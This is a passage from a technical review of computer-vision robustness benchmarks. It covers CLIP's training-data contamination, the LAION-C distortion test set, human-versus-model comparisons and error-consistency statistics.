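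Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether the natural images and the renditions cover the same objects, so some classes may be rarer in one group. Because the classifiers make mistakes, a few renditions probably also remain among the natural images. If so, the 17.8% somewhat overestimates what CLIP can do without renditions.

### Why the two results are compatible

The 2023 experiment seems to show that CLIP's robustness doesn't come from contamination, while the 2024 one seems to show that it does, but they tested different kinds of contamination. Pruning removed the sketches closest to the test images but left most other renditions in place. The 2024 team ran their classifiers on the version pruned for all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or about 12 million, were renditions. LAION-200M originally had about 16 million, so pruning had removed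 only about a quarter of them.

The pruned CLIP could therefore still learn what sketches look like from other subjects and combine this with what it knew about terriers from photographs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this more directly. They trained small CLIP models mostly on photographs, added pictures in other styles, and measured accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes:

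| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The other styles, plus sketches of classes that are wrong answers in the test | 28.1 |
| The other styles, plus sketches of classes that don't appear in the test | 36.9 |
| The other styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

About 11 of the 25 points between the first row and the last come from seeing other non-photographic styles, and 7 come from seeing sketches of unrelated things. Only the last 7 require sketches of the tested classes. The pruning experiment corresponds roughly to losing those last 7 points, and training on natural images alone corresponds to returning to the first row.

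Accuracy in the middle row was slightly lower than with no sketches at all, so partial exposure can do harm. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen sketches of cats but never of dogs may learn that a sketch is always one of the classes it has seen in that style. Their models are much smaller than the LAION-trained ones, so the differences between the rows may not be the same at web scale.

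CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore come largely from training on other renditions, and little from copies of the test images. This doesn't explain its scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. Removing renditions from the training data hardly changed CLIP's effective robustness on those two sets. LAION may well contain many photographs of chairs lying on their sides, but training a classifier to find every unusual viewpoint would be much harder than training one to find every sketch.

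### What the newer test sets inherit

Whether a newer test set shares these problems depends on where its images come from and which shift it applies:

| Test set | Source of the images | Can older web data contain the source images? | Is the shift common on the web? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet photographs | Yes | Yes, for blur, fog and compression |
| ImageNet-E | ImageNet photographs | Yes | Probably, for small or off-centre animals |
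| LANCE | ImageNet photographs | Yes | Depends on the edit |
| PUG: ImageNet | 3D models from Sketchfab | Not the test images, but perhaps pictures of the same models | Partly |
| ImageNet-D, Goldilocks | Text prompts | No | Rarely, for the strangest combinations |
| CNS-Bench | Text prompts | No | Yes, for cartoons, paintings and snow |

ImageNet-3DCC inherits all the leakage of ImageNet's evaluation photographs. Each photograph appears in 60 versions, so 2,281 leaked photographs would become 136,860 leaked test images out of three million. ImageNet-E also inherits leakage through its photographed animals. LAION-C uses new distortions but also starts from ImageNet's evaluation photographs. Li and colleagues named each of its files so that it can be traced to the original photograph, which makes leaked ones easy to exclude.

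Researchers should use that link to search for the original photographs, because a search with the altered images will often fail. The 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the altered photographs in the Flickr30k test, and heavy fog or a new background could hide a match just as well.

Inherited leakage can make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose that having seen a photograph raises a model's accuracy on it by 13 points, but not once fog covers it. If 4.6% of the photographs have leaked, accuracy on the clean set is 0.6 points too high and accuracy in fog is correct, so the measured drop is 0.6 points too large. With Mayilvahanan and colleagues' count of 70 photographs, the error would be only about 0.02 points. Both errors are small compared with most of the drops on these test sets, but 0.6 points could matter for some of ImageNet-E's reconstruction results, where several models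 lose less than a point.

Older models can't have seen newly generated test images. The LAION data used to train Stable Diffusion, for example, can't contain the pictures that Stable Diffusion later generated for ImageNet-D or CNS-Bench. But new pictures can still have a familiar style. LAION contains millions of cartoons and paintings like those in CNS-Bench. CLIP's excellent scores on CNS-Bench are probably due partly to this familiarity and partly to CLIP's role in filtering the pictures. Comparing the CLIP model trained only on natural images with the one trained on a random selection, separately for the styles and the weather, would show how much the familiarity helps.

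Generated test sets also lose their advantage with age. Once the images are online, the next crawl can collect them, possibly with the class name in the accompanying text. Testing a model trained on 2026 web data on ImageNet-D therefore requires searching that data for copies, which was unnecessary for a 2022 model. Unlike ObjectNet's makers, the makers of generated sets can easily get new pictures by running the same prompts with new starting noise. If a model does much worse on the new pictures than on the published ones, while older models score the same on both, it has probably seen the published set.

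## LAION-C: distortions invented to be absent from the web

Most of the generated test sets aim for realistic pictures, and the more realistic a picture is, the more likely web data already contains something similar. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues (a different team from ImageNet-E's) instead distorted ImageNet photographs so strangely that even a web-scale training set should contain nothing like the results.

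The LAION-C paper argues that noise, blur and compression are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on LAION. A search of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words easily turned up examples, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that such a model can handle unfamiliar images.

### How saturated ImageNet-C is

Li and colleagues report that their models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays above or close to 60% and falls only slightly as severity increases. This leaves room for improvement, but the average includes older networks, and the best models do much better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for its largest model and 30.0 for SigLIP 2 (lower is better). The two models score within a point of each other on ordinary ImageNet, so ImageNet-C still separates some of the strongest models of 2025.

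Zero-shot CLIP is far from saturating ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 25.7%, with 13.0% on Gaussian noise and 33.5% on JPEG compression. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model that adapts to the test images reaches 36.1%, 11.6 points more than without adaptation. These scores are presumably for the highest severity, as is usual in such work. CLIP must have seen millions of JPEGs in training, but most were probably only lightly compressed, which doesn't seem to prepare it for heavy compression. The evidence for saturation therefore comes mainly from large models with further training on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues mostly test models of this kind.

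### The six distortions

Each distortion has five severities:

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide | Edges and texture |
| Glitched | Slides rectangular regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions | Overall layout |
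| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes of colour | 224 to 60 columns of strokes | Texture and outlines |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes | View of the object, range of colours |
| Stickers | Pastes 16 × 16 pixel pieces of other photographs at random | 100 to 1,200 pieces | View of the object |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels | Local lighting |

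(The paper's text describes the Mosaic numbers as the size of the grid, but a caption calls them tile sizes. Only the caption fits the results, since accuracy falls as the numbers rise.)

The 1,200 stickers at the highest severity have a combined area six times that of the picture. Li and colleagues estimate that the stickers hide 92% of the object at that severity and 66% at the mildest. Geometric Shapes hides similar amounts.

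LAION-C has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, which combine 285 of ImageNet's classes. For each broad class, Li and colleagues drew 500 photographs at random from ImageNet's evaluation set. They removed any that showed objects from two of the classes or required special cultural knowledge, and used 273 per class. With six distortions and five severities, this gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 images. For a model trained on 1,000 classes, the score for "dog" is the average of the probabilities it gives to the dog classes.

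Broad classes make it possible to compare models with people, because few people could choose among 1,000 labels. They also avoid disputes over dog breeds. However, Mosaic and Stickers undo some of the filtering, because they paste in pieces of photographs that may show other classes. When asked for the main object in a mosaic of a fruit, GPT-4o wrongly answered "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

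### Whether LAION-C is further from web data

Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is more out-of-distribution than ImageNet-C for models trained on LAION, citing the search for examples, lower accuracy, and a larger FID.

The search found noisy and blurry pictures in LAION. But the paper reports no similar search for LAION-C's own distortions, and some of them resemble images already on the web. Photomosaics and glitch art are popular genres, and a public program for making glitched images inspired the code for Glitched. Vertical Lines and Luminance Checkerboard seem much less likely to have close equivalents.

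Lower accuracy is weak evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar to a model, because an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. A model can't classify a photograph taken with the lens cap on, however many black pictures it has seen. Li and colleagues also strengthened each distortion until either people or a ViT-B could only guess the class at the highest severity, so low scores partly result from that choice.

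*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, to which the distortions in both ImageNet-C and LAION-C should be largely new. The model scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity but only 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle severity. LAION-C is therefore much harder even for a model without web-scale training, so its difficulty for web-scale models may have nothing to do with whether its distortions appear on the web.

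A more informative question would be whether web data helps less on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Some published scores suggest its benefit on LAION-C is limited. A ViT-B/16 trained on the larger ImageNet collection scores 47.1%, ahead of a ViT-B/32 (36.4%) and a ConvNeXt-B (42.3%), both pre-trained on two billion LAION images. All three have similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but they differ in design as well as data. Comparing many such models on both test sets would provide much stronger evidence.

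For the third argument, Li and colleagues computed FID from CLIP's features and found that LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. They don't give the distance for the undistorted photographs, so we can't tell how much of either number comes from the distortions. FID also compares whole collections, whereas a model can learn from a small part of one. If one in a thousand of LAION's 2.32 billion English-captioned images were a photomosaic, the model would have over two million photomosaics to learn from, but LAION's average features would barely change.

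LAION-C is probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, mainly because its distortions are odd. The size of the difference is unknown and surely varies by distortion. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers to find renditions in LAION, and the same approach could find mosaics and glitched pictures there.

### Scores and the fine-tuning check

Average accuracy over the five severities, in per cent (guessing gives 6.25%):

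| Distortion | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned on the distortions | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
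| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 57.3 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

ViT-H is a large vision transformer pre-trained on LAION with CLIP's method. The two EVA models are vision transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. All three were then trained further on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 scores 19.9% overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 50.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current vision-language models would perform.

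The overall scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but Luminance Checkerboard is nearly saturated. EVA-G reaches 97.2%, and a CLIP-trained ViT-L reaches 98.6%.

Li and colleagues say that LAION-C separates models better than older test sets. They report a standard deviation of about 27% across nine LAION-trained models, compared with about 10% on other sets. The 27% probably includes differences between severity levels, which don't help compare models. The standard deviation is only about 10 points among the four LAION-trained models whose overall scores they list.

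Model rankings on the two test sets are similar but not identical. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings have a Kendall's τ of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests and about 17% are in opposite orders.

To check that the distorted images can still be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed. The distorted images therefore contain enough information for a model to classify them much more accurately than ViT-H did before fine-tuning.

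This doesn't mean the object is still recognisable. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses cues that people don't, and a patch of visible water may be enough to guess "fish". At the highest severity of Stickers, even the fine-tuned model gets only 14.3%, so most of those images are probably close to unsolvable and add little to a comparison of models.

ViT-H's scores before fine-tuning need checking because they are inconsistent. In the paper's breakdown by severity, they average about 45% on Stickers and 12% on Geometric Shapes, but the figures given elsewhere are 24.6% and 64.4%. The scores after fine-tuning agree better, so the main conclusion still holds, but the exact size of the gain on these two distortions is uncertain.

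### The comparison with people

Nineteen students took part in the laboratory experiment. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants first practised with other distortions so that they couldn't get used to the test distortions beforehand. Each person then classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on distorted images, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The models' lead comes entirely from Luminance Checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. On these three, EVA-G averages 77% and the average person 39%. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, EVA-G averages 58% and the average person 55%. The best people do about as well as the best models on those distortions, and they beat every model at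 the highest severity of Vertical Lines.

The "best person" scores are less precise than they look. Each participant seems to have seen only two distortions, so each distortion was probably shown to about six people, with 300 images per person. The standard error of one person's score is up to 2.9 points, so the half-point gap between the best person and EVA02-L on Glitched is well within sampling error. The "best person" also varies by distortion. But sampling error can't explain the 40-point lead on Geometric Shapes.

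People may have done worse because of the time limit, though 2.5 seconds is fairly generous for recognising an object. Li and colleagues think models may do well on covered objects by using the small pieces of background still visible. Testing models on the same images with the object removed would show how much they rely on the background.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether their mistakes fall on the same ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the agreement expected by chance is

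c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, if their errors are independent. With c_obs as the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person gets 60% of the images right and a model gets 80%. They agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The agreement expected by chance is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. If they actually agree on 70% of the images, κ = 0.14 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.32. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

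For LAION-C, Li and colleagues report κ values between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They may well be right, but κ is hard to interpret here.

κ has an upper limit when two observers differ in accuracy. In the example above, the two observers can agree on at most 80% of the images, so κ can't exceed 0.55. On Luminance Checkerboard, where EVA-G scores 97.2% and the average person 53.1%, the limit is about 0.06. The model would look unlike a person on this distortion even if it failed only on images that people also missed. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) describe this general problem in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and point out that the LAION-C results have no confidence intervals. Two of them also worked on LAION-C.

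Mixing easy and hard images has the opposite effect. Suppose a person and a model each recognise 90% of the mildly distorted images and 10% of the severely distorted ones, with independent errors at each level. They agree on 82% of the images at each level. Each has an overall accuracy of 50%, so the expected agreement is 50% and κ is 0.64. All of that apparent similarity comes from both being less accurate on severe distortions. Li and colleagues appear to compare each model with a single list of all the human responses, which would have this effect.

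Every participant saw different images, so the experiment also has no baseline for how consistently two people fail on the same images. Without one, it is hard to say whether 0.4 is low.

Older distorted images provide better evidence on this point. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 52 models and added confidence intervals. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people, although many differences between individual models weren't statistically significant. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the same human data but grouped the images by how hard people found them. No model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with one another. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving out images on which people can only guess, which would exclude some of LAION-C's highest severities.

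Training for robustness doesn't seem to close the gap either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgements with those of 17 adversarially trained classifiers. The models agreed with people on 61% to 73% of the judgements, below the ceiling of 86% to 88% estimated from agreement among people, and more robust models weren't more human-like.

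### Whether artificial distortions matter in practice

LAION-C includes images that no camera would produce, such as a picture covered in 1,200 stickers, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to edited images was at best a weak guide to robustness on real ones. Li and colleagues reply that the distortions stand in for situations absent from a model's training data. They accept artificial images because any realistic corruption is likely to be on the web already.

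This reply depends on robustness being a fairly general ability, so that a model that handles one strange distortion will also handle others. The scores partly support that, since large modern models beat older networks on nearly every distortion. But the large BEiT v2, another vision transformer, scores 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where a ResNet-50 scores 21.2%, even though the two distortions hide about the same share of the object. If these scores are right, success on one invented distortion can be a poor predictor of success even on a similar one. However, the BEiT v2 scores resemble the inconsistent ViT-H figures, so they may reflect an error in the evaluation.

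*Back to Source* offers a small test against real pictures. Yang and colleagues applied nine existing adaptation methods and their own to the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. Accuracy for some of them, in per cent:

| Method | ImageNet-C | LAION-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8 | 16.2 | 28.1 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Tent | 58.1 | 0.8 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
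| EATA | 59.9 | 23.4 | 29.9 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| DPCore | 61.7 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49.0 |
| Their method | 60.6 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 |

Tent adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, which can reinforce mistakes when most predictions are wrong. It helps on ImageNet-C but fails completely on LAION-C, so testing on ImageNet-C alone would miss this danger. But Tent does no harm on the three sets of unaltered images, including ImageNet-A, where the model's initial accuracy is only 28.1%. In this case, failure on artificial images didn't predict failure on real ones.

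The same four methods score highest on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, so LAION-C adds little here for choosing a good method. These results come from one ImageNet-trained model and can't be compared directly with the scores that Li and colleagues report. Tent's 0.8% is far below the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 classes, so the test apparently used ImageNet's full list of classes. A more direct test of Li and colleagues' argument would check, across many web-scale models, whether LAION-C predicts accuracy on newly collected real photographs better than ImageNet-C does.
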